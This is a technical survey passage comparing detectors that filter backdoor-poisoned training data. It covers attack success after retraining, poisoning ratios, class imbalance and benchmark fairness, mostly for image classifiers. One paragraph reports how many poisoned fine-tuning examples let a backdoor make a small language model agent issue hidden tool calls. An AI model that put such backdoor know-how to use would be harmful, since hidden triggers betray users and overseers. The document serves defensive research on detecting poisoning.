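Pal and colleagues retrained models after removing the images that MSPC flagged. For BadNets, the ASR fell from about 100% to below 1% on all three datasets. The Blended results were very different. The table gives averages over three runs with 10% of the data poisoned. The number of poisoned images left is estimated from the TPR and each dataset's approximate size.

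| Dataset | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 99.9% | 10.4% | about 5 | 3.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.99 | 97.9% | 0.6% | about 210 | 32.4% |
| 200-class ImageNet | 0.98 | 93.5% | 0.3% | about 1,700 | 89.3% |

After removal, the backdoor was weakest on the dataset with the lowest AUROC and the highest FPR. On the ImageNet subset, most detection measures looked excellent, but the attack still worked on nearly nine in ten triggered images. The TPR there was 93.5%, which left about 1,700 of the roughly 26,000 poisoned images in the training set. These were enough to keep the backdoor working, even though they made up less than 1% of the remaining data.

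For WaNet on CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues report an average ASR of 32.9% after retraining, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points over three runs. Those figures match two runs with an ASR of about 0% and one with about 99%, so no run was near the average. The TPR averaged 87.9% with a standard deviation of 17 points, which matches two runs where MSPC found every poisoned image and one where it found about 64%. If the run with the low TPR was also the one with the high ASR, MSPC removed the backdoor completely twice and missed about 1,800 poisoned images the third time.

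### Counting what is left

If the attacker plants $P$ poisoned examples, the number left after filtering is

$$m = (1 - \text{TPR})\,P$$

A detector with a true positive rate of 98% misses 10 of 500 poisoned examples, but 500 of 25,000. Pan and colleagues therefore count the poisoned images that remain after removal. In their BadNets and Blended tests on CIFAR-10, leaving more than 30 could still allow an attack success rate above 30%, and they treat such a defence as a failure.

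The number of poisoned examples left in the data matters more than the percentage found, because the new model learns the trigger only from those that remain. If the same number remain, it makes no difference whether the attacker started with 100 poisoned images or 10,000. The clean data does little to keep the model from learning the trigger, because none of it pairs the trigger with a correct label.

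In Carlini and Terzis's *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples gave about the same attack success rate whether the training set had 50,000 examples or three million. With 75 poisoned examples, the rate stayed high up to a million training examples but dropped at two and three million, as clean data diluted the attack.

*SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, describes 161 fine-tuning runs of a small language model with different amounts of poisoned and benign data. The backdoor never reached an attack success rate of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did. The success rate showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the share of poisoned data.

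In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted 500 BadNets images in CIFAR-10 and retrained the model from scratch after removing a random 10% of them, then 20%, and so on. The model's accuracy on triggered images didn't improve until they had removed at least 80% of the poison. A detector that found 70% of the poison would have done no better on this measure than one that found none.

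### Thirty is not a safe limit

Some attacks need far more examples than others to create a backdoor. The next table comes from Pan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The detector Beatrix compares detailed statistics of a model's activations with those for clean images.

| Attack | Detector | Planted | TPR | Left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | ASSET | 25 | 92.0% | 2 | 9.7% |
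| Narcissus | Beatrix | 25 | 12.0% | 22 | 90.4% |
| Label-consistent | Spectral signatures | 500 | 80.2% | 99 | 10.6% |
| BadNets | Spectral signatures | 2,500 | 95.6% | 109 | 48.4% |
| Blended | Beatrix | 2,500 | 67.9% | 803 | 94.9% |
| WaNet | Beatrix | 5,000 | 82.2% | 890 | 2.1% |

A limit of 30 would let the entire Narcissus attack through, but would reject a defence that worked against WaNet. Beatrix left behind more WaNet images than Blended ones, yet only the Blended backdoor survived.

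One possible reason is that a slight warp is hard to learn, so WaNet needs more examples than a blended pattern does. Another is that Beatrix, like Telltale, may have missed mainly the WaNet images with the weakest effect on the model. An evaluator could test which explanation is right by retraining with 890 randomly chosen WaNet images. If the backdoor came back, Beatrix must have removed the images with the stronger effect.

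The particular examples a filter misses can also help the attacker. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for captioned images on 19 attack configurations. The filter removed 98.4% of the poison on average, and in 13 configurations the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after retraining. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the filter found 91.3% of the poison, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. A separate control showed that the missed examples were enough to sustain most of the attack. Removing only the poison that the filter had found left a success rate of 79.0%, while removing all of it left 1.6%.

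One result in Pan and colleagues' tests is probably a mistake. SPECTRE removed 499 of the 500 poisoned images in the label-consistent attack (a TPR of 99.8%), but the ASR after retraining was still 100%. Spectral signatures left 99 of the poisoned images in place, and the ASR was only 10.6%. SPECTRE's ASR and clean accuracy both match the figures for no defence, so someone may have copied the wrong row or retrained on the unfiltered data. SPECTRE's average ASR over seven attacks is 50.9%, worse than Beatrix's 39.0%. If the doubtful ASR were about 1%, SPECTRE's average would be about 37%, slightly better than Beatrix's.

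### Random, oracle and clean controls

A low ASR after retraining doesn't by itself show that the detector chose well, since deleting enough data at random would also remove most of the poison. The ASR would also be low if the attack had barely worked to begin with. One attack that Li, Xiao and colleagues tested had an ASR of 0.02% before any filtering, and they treat it as a control instead of a success.

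Yang and colleagues compared SCR with three controls. The random control removes the same number of images from each class as SCR, chosen at random. The oracle control removes exactly the poisoned images. The full-clean control trains on the original, unpoisoned dataset. The table gives averages over the attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset | Training data | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy | ASR |
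|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random removal | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| | SCR | 94.6% | 93.0% | 0.5% |
| | Oracle | 94.9% | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| | Full clean | 95.0% | 92.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Random removal | 74.3% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| | SCR | 74.8% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| | Oracle | 74.6% | 89.9% | 0.2% |
| | Full clean | 74.5% | 87.0% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random removal | 62.9% | 67.6% | 59.6% |
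| | SCR | 63.1% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| | Oracle | 63.0% | 88.2% | 1.1% |
| | Full clean | 63.0% | 82.0% | – |

The random control shows that SCR's success depends on which images it removes. It is a demanding control because it removes the same number of images from each class as SCR does. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-100, the target class had about 500 clean and 2,500 poisoned images, and SCR's rates imply that it removed about 2,700 of the 3,000. Removing that many at random would leave about 220 poisoned images and 45 clean ones, which helps explain why random removal lowered the ASR on CIFAR-100 and hurt the target class so badly.

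The oracle control shows what perfect detection would achieve. Its ASR is slightly above zero because even a model without a backdoor sometimes misclassifies a triggered image as the target class. SCR's ASR is lower still, but an ASR below the oracle's doesn't indicate better detection, because no method can remove more poison than the oracle. SCR also removed clean images of the target class, which probably made the model less likely to predict that class.

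Losing those clean images also lowers SCR's accuracy on the target class, which is 2.3 points below the oracle's on CIFAR-10, 3.6 below on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 below on Tiny ImageNet. This has little effect on overall accuracy because the target class is only one of 10, 100 or 200. Compared with full-clean training, SCR's target-class accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and less than a point lower on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a point is a single image, and small gaps there mean little.

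An oracle that removes only the poisoned examples can also show that a loss of accuracy didn't come from the detector's errors. After TraceGuard filtered data poisoned by an attack called BadCLIP++, accuracy on clean inputs fell from about 98% to 94.5%. Removing only the poisoned examples lowered it to 94.1%, so false positives don't explain the drop. The model had evidently learned something useful from the poisoned examples as well.

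### Cost, chance and the training recipe

Retraining properly takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors in 30 combinations of attack and dataset, so retraining after every detection test would take 270 training runs, or 2,700 with ten repeats of each. They retrained only for SCR and its controls. For a large language model, repeating the original training even once may be infeasible.

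Repeated training runs matter most when the amount of remaining poison is close to what the backdoor needs. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the random seed determined which runs near that boundary acquired the backdoor, and the training loss did not predict which ones would. A defence that fails one time in three will still succeed in all of three runs about 30% of the time. An average can also hide failures, as it did for MSPC against WaNet, so it is better to publish the ASR of every run.

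The variation isn't always so large. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports ten filterings that each left 54 poisoned recordings, 1% of the original number. Across the ten, the standard deviation was 5.8 points for ASR and 0.6 points for clean accuracy.

The result of a single run can also be hard to interpret. When Li, Xiao and colleagues removed a fixed 5% of the data under an attack called Text-Guided Backdoor, using one training seed, the ASR rose from 31% to 59%. The deleted examples may have been weakening the backdoor, or the increase may be due to the choice of seed.

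The result also depends on how the evaluator trains the new model. Pal and colleagues left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images, because it can weaken a backdoor. A defender who uses augmentation might get a lower ASR from the same filtered dataset. Carlini and Terzis also found larger models easier to backdoor. The number of examples an attack needs varies between set-ups too. After Beatrix filtered CIFAR-10, 890 WaNet images remained but the backdoor didn't work, while Yang and colleagues got an ASR above 80% on CIFAR-100 with 500.

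Retraining is also only one way to use the flagged examples, and Pal and colleagues say they don't advocate it. Another is unlearning, which trains the existing model to stop giving those examples their labels. Pan and colleagues tested ASSET against an attacker who knew the method and had disguised the BadNets images. ASSET found 60.6% of them, and retraining left an ASR of 58.3%. Unlearning with the same list cut the ASR to 3.2%, while clean accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 89.4%. But unlearning needs a fairly pure list. Against a disguised label-consistent attack, ASSET flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and accuracy after unlearning was 71.2%.

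Goel and colleagues found that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights most closely tied to the flagged examples, could remove a BadNets backdoor when only a tenth of the poison had been identified. The method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points. A detector that finds too little poison for retraining to remove the backdoor can therefore still find enough for a different repair method to work.

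### What a defender can measure

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy, given some test data with reliable labels, but can't measure the attack success rate (ASR). Only the evaluator can measure the ASR or count the poisoned examples left. A test that uses either one to choose a cutoff, or to decide when to stop removing data, is an oracle setting because it relies on information the defender wouldn't have.

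The flagged examples can serve as a partial substitute. When Goel and colleagues tuned their repair methods, they counted how many of the identified poisoned images changed class after the repair. A defender could do the same with a retrained model. If the flagged images are mostly trucks labelled "bird", and a model that never trained on them still classifies them as birds, the backdoor has probably survived. This check fails for clean-label attacks, because the flagged images really do show birds, and it can't test for a trigger that the detector missed altogether.

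## How rankings change with the attack, the poisoning ratio and the dataset

Papers that introduce a detector usually compare it with older ones by averaging results over several attacks. The ranking depends on the attacks included, their poisoning ratios, the dataset and the training method. Changing one of these can move a detector from first place to last.

### One attack can decide an average

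Pal and colleagues compared MSPC with four other methods on CIFAR-10. One of them, SD-FCT, measures how far an image's representation shifts under rotation and similar changes. TUAP is a clean-label attack with a computed trigger, and Trojan is a dirty-label attack with a patch. The table gives AUROCs.

| Attack | MSPC | STRIP | ABL | SD-FCT | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.832 |
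| Blended | 0.953 | 0.996 | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.503 |
| Label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.697 | 0.542 | 0.925 |
| TUAP | 0.928 | 0.986 | 0.772 | 0.692 | 0.813 |
| Trojan | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.769 |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.896 | 0.844 | 0.412 | 0.726 |
| DFST | 0.575 | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.905 | 0.138 | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.656 |
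| Average without Adaptive-Blend | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.843 | 0.764 | 0.703 |

MSPC has the highest mean, although STRIP beats it on six of the eight attacks. Without Adaptive-Blend, STRIP leads on the mean, 0.947 to 0.893. STRIP also has the highest median across all eight attacks, 0.987 to 0.942.

The large drops occur when an attack breaks a method's assumption. Adaptive-Blend breaks STRIP's assumption of a dominant trigger, DFST breaks MSPC's assumption of a single mask, and Blended breaks SPC's assumption that the trigger survives brightening.

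Adaptive-Blend also has a much lower poisoning ratio than the others (0.3% versus 10%), so the table can't show whether STRIP failed because of the attack's design or because there was so little poison.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, reran both methods on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. STRIP's earlier failure on Adaptive-Blend, which had put MSPC ahead, didn't recur. STRIP found 87.6% of the Adaptive-Blend images and MSPC found 84.4%, with FPRs of 20.5% and 18.5%. MSPC still had the higher average TPR, 85.6% against 57.1%, but this time because STRIP missed most of the WaNet and Trojan images and all of the Narcissus ones.

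### Twenty-five Narcissus images

The ranking that Pan and colleagues reported when they introduced ASSET also depends heavily on one attack, Narcissus. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET had an average TPR of 95.8%, and the best older method, confusion training, averaged 83.5%. Without Narcissus, confusion training would lead by 97.5% to 96.4%, though with an average FPR of 5.0%, compared with 1.7% for ASSET.

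Six of the seven older detectors found none of the 25 Narcissus images, and Beatrix found three. ASSET found 23, but it also flagged about 170 clean images, so only about 12% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

The trigger or the small number of images could explain these failures. Pan and colleagues also tested 25 BadNets images, which helps to separate the two explanations. Confusion training found 24 of them and ABL found 18, so the likely problem for these methods is the Narcissus trigger, which resembles a real feature and is slow to learn. Spectral signatures found none of the BadNets images, SPECTRE found two and activation clustering found three, so these methods would probably have failed on 25 images with almost any trigger.

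The newer rerun supports most of this. On Narcissus, Lin and colleagues report a TPR of 12.1% for spectral signatures, 9.3% for activation clustering, 1.8% for ABL and zero for STRIP. Confusion training reached 22.1% but also flagged 17.5% of the clean images, so it did little better than chance. ASSET again found 92%, but it was no longer the only effective method. MSPC found 82.4% and several newer methods found more than 90%, mostly with many more false positives than ASSET.

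### Dirty labels and clean labels

Yang and colleagues tested SCR and eight other detectors on twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Eight of the attacks change labels, and the other four are clean-label attacks: the label-consistent attack, SIG, BAAT (which uses a meaningful attribute of the picture as the trigger) and COMBAT (which trains a network to produce triggers). The detectors rank very differently when their results are averaged separately for each group.

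| Detector | Average TPR, dirty-label | Average TPR, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| PSBD | 97.0% | 28.2% |
| AGPD | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| SPECTRE | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 79.6% | 90.3% |
| Beatrix | 73.8% | 95.9% |
| Confusion training | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| SCAn | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| FLARE | 37.2% | 49.3% |

PSBD is the best of the older methods on dirty-label attacks and one of the worst on clean-label ones. It looks for predictions that stay the same under dropout. In a clean-label attack, the model can recognise the object as well as the trigger, so it may rely on the trigger less. PSBD did well on only one clean-label attack, the label-consistent attack, where it found 95.8% of the poisoned images. This fits the explanation, because that attack distorts the object and forces the model to rely on the patch.

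AGPD, the activation-gradient detector from Yuan and colleagues, found no poisoned images in three of the four clean-label tests. In the label-consistent test, it instead flagged 15.7% of the clean images. That is more images than one class contains, so AGPD had evidently searched the wrong classes.

Confusion training has the opposite pattern, succeeding on these clean-label attacks but averaging low on dirty-label ones. The average is low because it found none of the Adaptive-Blend images and none of those from BPP, an attack that reduces an image's range of colours. Yang and colleagues didn't test it on Narcissus, so their results don't show that it works on all clean-label attacks.

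A detector's result on one attack can also depend on which other attacks are in the dataset. Pan and colleagues put four dirty-label attacks into CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own target class, for a total poisoning ratio of 21%. Spectral signatures then found 98.4% of the images from ISSBA (another name for SSBA), compared with none when ISSBA was the only attack. Its FPR also rose from 1.5% to 27.2%, so the extra poison probably helped by enlarging the method's quota. ABL's TPR on Blended fell from 93.4% to 6.7%. ASSET and confusion training kept their TPRs above 80% on all four attacks.

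### From 25 poisoned images to 25,000

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the poisoning ratio by varying the number of poisoned images while keeping the attack and dataset the same. The table shows how many BadNets images each detector missed.

| Detector | 25 planted (0.05%) | 500 (1%) | 2,500 (5%) | 10,000 (20%) | 25,000 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 0 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Confusion training | 1 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 25,000 |
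| SPECTRE | 23 | 23 | 109 | 170 | 158 |
| Beatrix | 13 | 13 | 155 | 113 | 264 |
| ABL | 7 | 32 | 365 | 4,590 | 1,944 |
| Activation clustering | 22 | 416 | 238 | 1,086 | 774 |
| STRIP | 19 | 446 | 1,866 | 330 | 1,001 |
| Spectral signatures | 25 | 37 | 109 | 817 | 7,963 |

Confusion training is the best or second-best method in the first four columns and the worst in the last, where it found nothing. With a blended trigger, it began to fail at a lower poisoning ratio and missed 3,659 of 10,000 images. SPECTRE, by contrast, missed 92% of the BadNets images at the lowest ratio and less than 1% at the highest.

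At very low ratios, the poison has too little influence on whatever the detector measures. Twenty-five images barely affect the main direction of variation in a class of 5,000, and they are too few to form one of two natural clusters. Methods that train on small batches rarely see any poison, since a batch of 128 images from this dataset has only about a 6% chance of containing any. ASSET without its inner loop was already affected at higher ratios, with its TPR on BadNets falling from 96.6% at a ratio of 20% to 39.0% at 5%.

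At very high poisoning ratios, poisoned images can outnumber clean ones in the target class. If 25,000 stamped images carry the label "bird", they outnumber the real birds, and the average and spread of the class mostly reflect the stamped images. Rules that look for a minority then flag the real birds. Confusion training may fail for a different reason. Pan and colleagues suggest that its fixed settings suit only the small ratios on which its developers tuned it.

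The first and last columns of this table are hard to interpret. In the first, even a detector that found nothing would pass Pan and colleagues' limit of 30 remaining images. In the last, false positives matter a great deal, but the table doesn't include them. SPECTRE's usual quota of 1.5 times the number of poisoned images would be 37,500 images here, three quarters of the dataset. With a list that long, missing only 158 poisoned images would be weak evidence about the ranking.

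### The same ratio in a smaller class

Many detectors examine one label at a time, so they respond to the poisoned share of the target class. If the attacker relabels images from other classes, the poisoning ratio is $\pi$, and the target class originally made up a fraction $q$ of the dataset, that share is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\pi}{\pi + q}$$

Tamang tested the same stamped square on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays in two classes. The target class made up about a quarter of the X-rays, compared with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images. The next table lists the six tests in order of $\varepsilon$.

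| Dataset | Poisoning ratio | Poisoned share of target class | AUROC of spectral signatures | TPR of activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

The results of spectral signatures seem to depend much less on the type of image than on the share of the class that is poisoned. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, the method looks good on X-rays and useless on photographs, but when its results are sorted by that share, they fall almost steadily from top to bottom.

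The scoring formula predicts a decline like this. If the gap between the clean and poisoned groups dominates the variation, the typical poisoned score is larger than the typical clean score by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

which is 100 at a share of 9%, about 6.6 at 28% and 1 at 50%. Above 50%, clean images get the higher scores.

Activation clustering fails more abruptly because Tamang added a rule that treats a cluster as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of its class. The rule prevents many false alarms. But with half the class poisoned, the method flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, probably because the rule discarded the poisoned cluster, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images.

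Tamang also combined the two detectors by averaging each image's spectral rank with its clustering flag. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the X-rays. In the last CIFAR-10 test its AUROC was 0.545, the same as for spectral signatures alone, because clustering added no useful information. Combining two detectors helps little when both need the poison to be a minority of its class.

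### Three datasets, three runners-up

The November 2026 comparison from Yang and colleagues covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Of the nine methods, SCR has the highest average TPR on all three datasets, but the second-best method is different on each. SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a model trained in a way that strengthens backdoor traces.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
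|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Confusion training | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |

These averages cover different tests. Yang and colleagues left out COMBAT, SIG and the label-consistent attack on the two larger datasets because they couldn't get those attacks to succeed more than 80% of the time. Without those three attacks, SPECTRE still leads on CIFAR-10 with an average of 88.2%, but PSBD rises from fifth among the older methods to second. The amount of clean data also differs, from 300 images for CIFAR-10 to 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

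The poisoning ratio also differs between datasets for all but three of the nine shared attacks. The exceptions are Blended and BPP, both at 1%, and FTrojan, which alters an image's frequencies, at 5%. Averaged over these three attacks, the best older method is Beatrix on CIFAR-10 (98.2%), SCAn on CIFAR-100 (99.4%) and confusion training on Tiny ImageNet (99.6%). On CIFAR-10, SCAn has the lowest average of any method, at 65.5%. The ranking therefore still changes a lot between datasets when the attacks and ratios are the same, although three attacks are a small basis for a ranking.

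Even in these matched tests, the poisoned share of the target class varies. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, a dirty-label attack fills about 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet, because each class makes up less of the dataset. This probably explains SCAn's rise, since a second group within a class is easier to detect when it is large. SCAn missed the poisoned class in the BPP test on CIFAR-10 but found nearly all the BPP images on the other two datasets.

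SPECTRE also does worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Even when given the target class and the number of poisoned images, it found only 20.2% of the images poisoned by the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, compared with 99.8% on CIFAR-10. Choosing 500 images at random from the CIFAR-100 target class would have found half of the poisoned images.

Some of SPECTRE's better results on CIFAR-100 are about what random selection would achieve. Against BadNets, FTrojan and SSBA at a poisoning ratio of 5%, it found between 81.7% and 82.9% of the poisoned images. At this ratio the target class held about 2,500 poisoned images and only 500 clean ones, so choosing 2,500 images from it at random would have found about 83% of the poisoned ones.

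Pal and colleagues also report a small matched comparison on three datasets, using BadNets and Blended at 10% poisoning. STRIP has a higher average AUROC than MSPC on CIFAR-10 (0.998 versus 0.952) and a slightly higher one on Tiny ImageNet (0.998 versus 0.995). On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, MSPC has the higher average (0.991 versus 0.930).

### When one class dominates

All of these image benchmarks except the X-rays have classes of equal size. Real datasets often don't, and Lin and colleagues tested detectors on uneven versions of CIFAR-10. In one version, the largest class has 100 times as many images as each of the other nine. With 5,000 images in the large class and 50 in each of the others, the large class makes up 92% of the data. The attacker gives images from the small classes the large class's label.

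Their own method, RPP, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's output changes. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, the measure is

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\max_c \left|p_c(x) - p_c(x+\epsilon)\right|\right]$$

the average, over random noise $\epsilon$, of the largest change in any class's probability. A low value is suspicious, because a trigger should keep the prediction steady. In practice RPP uses three noisy copies of each image, and it takes its cutoff from 100 clean reference images. The table averages the results over ten attacks.

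| Detector | TPR, equal classes | FPR, equal classes | TPR, 100 to 1 | FPR, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 94.9% | 9.1% | 71.3% | 13.2% |
| MSPC | 85.6% | 19.0% | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| Confusion training | 83.3% | 10.0% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| ASSET | 81.5% | 14.4% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| SPC | 79.3% | 21.2% | 53.4% | 28.8% |
| Activation clustering | 65.6% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 65.4% | 8.3% | 24.0% | 7.6% |
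| STRIP | 57.1% | 16.6% | 24.3% | 21.0% |

Confusion training and ASSET drop from the upper half of this table to the bottom. Lin and colleagues explain that a model trained on data with one large class tends to predict that class for any input. Confusion training relies on clean images being hard to fit after it has scrambled the model, but clean images of the large class stay easy to fit. SPC keeps more of its TPR, but its FPR rises because the model may also keep predicting the large class for clean images after they are brightened.

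The uneven dataset also has about a ninth as many images as the full one, so some of the drop may come from having less data. The choice of target class matters too. In a separate BadNets test at the same imbalance, with a small class as the target, RPP found 99.9% of the poisoned images and flagged 2.9% of the clean ones. Lin and colleagues don't report results for the older detectors in that test.

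RPP's false positive rate (FPR) is higher than its theory allows. Its theorem caps the expected FPR at $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error level and $n$ is the number of clean reference images. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, the cap is 6.0%. The measured FPR on balanced CIFAR-10 reached 16.2% for Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack, and 19.6% for Narcissus. An unlucky set of reference images could add a few points, but hardly this many. The theorem treats the reference images and the clean training images as interchangeable, but they aren't quite, because the model has trained only on the training images and may respond more steadily to them.

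RPP also did worse on naturally imbalanced data. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it found between 74.8% and 87.1% of the poisoned images in each of six attacks, with false positive rates from 10.9% to 24.3%.

### Training without labels, or from an existing model

Most of these tests use a classifier trained from scratch on labelled images. Pan and colleagues also tried self-supervised learning, in which an encoder first learns representations from unlabelled images and the developer then fits a final layer with a small labelled set. They poisoned only the unlabelled images. They left out STRIP and confusion training, which need labels, and adapted five other methods, for example by running activation clustering on the whole dataset at once instead of on each class separately.

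The adapted older methods did badly on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a common self-supervised technique. The best of them, Beatrix, had an average TPR of 25.7%, compared with 95.0% for ASSET. In two of the three attacks, none of them found even 10% of the poison. Those two attacks, which used a checkerboard and a coloured square as triggers, had success rates below 10%, so there were few signs of a learned backdoor to detect.

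The third attack, CTRL, changes an image's frequencies and had a success rate of 81.4%. Beatrix found 73.4% of the poisoned images and ASSET found 97.4%. ASSET's TPR stayed above 90% on CIFAR-10 with three other self-supervised techniques, but Pan and colleagues didn't test the older methods with those techniques.

Transfer learning starts from a model already trained on other data. Clean and poisoned images are then harder to separate by their representations, which Pan and colleagues attribute to what the model learned from that earlier data. They ran the same four attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

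| Detector | Average TPR, CIFAR-10 | Average TPR, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| SPECTRE | 70.4% | 39.1% |
| Confusion training | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Beatrix | 58.5% | 76.9% |
| STRIP | 55.2% | 51.8% |
| ABL | 54.7% | 72.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 46.7% | 27.0% |
| Activation clustering | 30.3% | 17.7% |

SPECTRE is the best older method on CIFAR-10 but the fifth best on STL-10. Confusion training does better on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, mostly because of one attack, Blended, where it found none of the backdoor data on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% of it on STL-10. Without Blended, its averages would be 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on STL-10. The two tests also use different kinds of network, so the difference in results may not be due to the images.

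Outside images, Pan and colleagues report one test on film reviews, with a few nonsense words as the trigger. ASSET found all the poisoned reviews with an FPR of 3.8%, while activation clustering found 79.8% of them with an FPR of 18.1%.

### What holds up in more than one study

The most consistent result is that older detectors do badly on some attacks. This is true of every older method in the main CIFAR-10 comparisons from Pal and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, although the attacks differ from method to method. In two studies three years apart, spectral signatures, activation clustering, ABL, STRIP and confusion training found few or no Narcissus images, while ASSET found about 92%.

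Several studies also support the claim that methods based on class statistics fail when much of a class is poisoned. Tamang found this for spectral signatures and activation clustering, and the CIFAR-100 results show it for SPECTRE. In the 2023 tests, WaNet filled about half of its target class, and SPECTRE's list of 7,500 images contained only 1% of the poison, whereas a random list of that length would have contained 15%.

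First place is much less consistent. In each of the four comparisons, the authors' own method ranks first by average AUROC or TPR. Other researchers have since retested two of these methods. In the balanced tests from Lin and colleagues, MSPC ranked fifth and ASSET seventh of thirteen by average TPR. ASSET's TPR on Sleeper Agent was 52.9%, compared with 96.6% in its original paper.

SCR's lead on all three datasets and RPP's lead under class imbalance are newer results, and each comes from a single study by the method's designers. The finding that confusion training and ASSET collapse under class imbalance also comes only from the RPP paper. The self-supervised and transfer learning results date from 2023, and none of the newer comparisons here repeats them.

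## Designing a fair comparison

Published results for the same detector often disagree, sometimes by far more than chance would explain. Three of these disagreements show which settings a fair comparison has to control.

### Three conflicting results

On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.9996 in the tests from Pal and colleagues. When Pan and colleagues ran STRIP on the same dataset and attack, it caught 25.4% of the poisoned images and flagged 11.5% of the clean ones. A bad cutoff can't explain the gap. A ROC curve through that point can't rise above 25.4% at any lower FPR, so even if it were perfect from there on,

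$$\text{AUROC} \leq 1 - 0.115 \times (1 - 0.254) \approx 0.914$$

STRIP must therefore have ranked the images less well in the second test.

The poisoning ratio is the most likely reason STRIP's results differ. Pal and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, while Pan and colleagues poisoned 5%. When Pan and colleagues varied the ratio, STRIP caught 11% of the poison at a ratio of 1%, 25% at 5% and 97% at 20%, so 10% falls in the range where detection rises steeply. The trigger may matter too, because "BadNets" doesn't refer to one fixed pattern. Lin and colleagues used a chessboard pattern under that name, and STRIP caught 98.5% of the poison at a false positive rate of 10.3%.

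On Sleeper Agent, ASSET had a TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 0.4% in its original paper. When Lin and colleagues reran it, the TPR fell to 52.9% and the FPR rose to 15.4%. Moving the cutoff can't raise the FPR while lowering the TPR, so the scores themselves must have been worse.

A weak attack isn't the reason either, because Sleeper Agent's ASR rose from 76.7% in the original test to more than 90% in the rerun, and a better-learned trigger should usually be easier to find. ASSET also flagged 17.8% of clean images in the rerun's BadNets test, compared with 0.55% in the original, so the cause probably isn't specific to Sleeper Agent. The two teams used different versions of ResNet-18 and trained them for different lengths of time. Lin and colleagues followed the recommended settings for each detector, but those settings may not suit every network.

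When Hou and colleagues introduced FLARE, it found at least 80.5% of the poisoned samples in each of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues reran it on twelve attacks, and it found an average of 41.3%. The choice of attacks doesn't explain the drop, because FLARE's average also falls from 99.6% to 41.4% on the five attacks with a single target class that appear in both papers.

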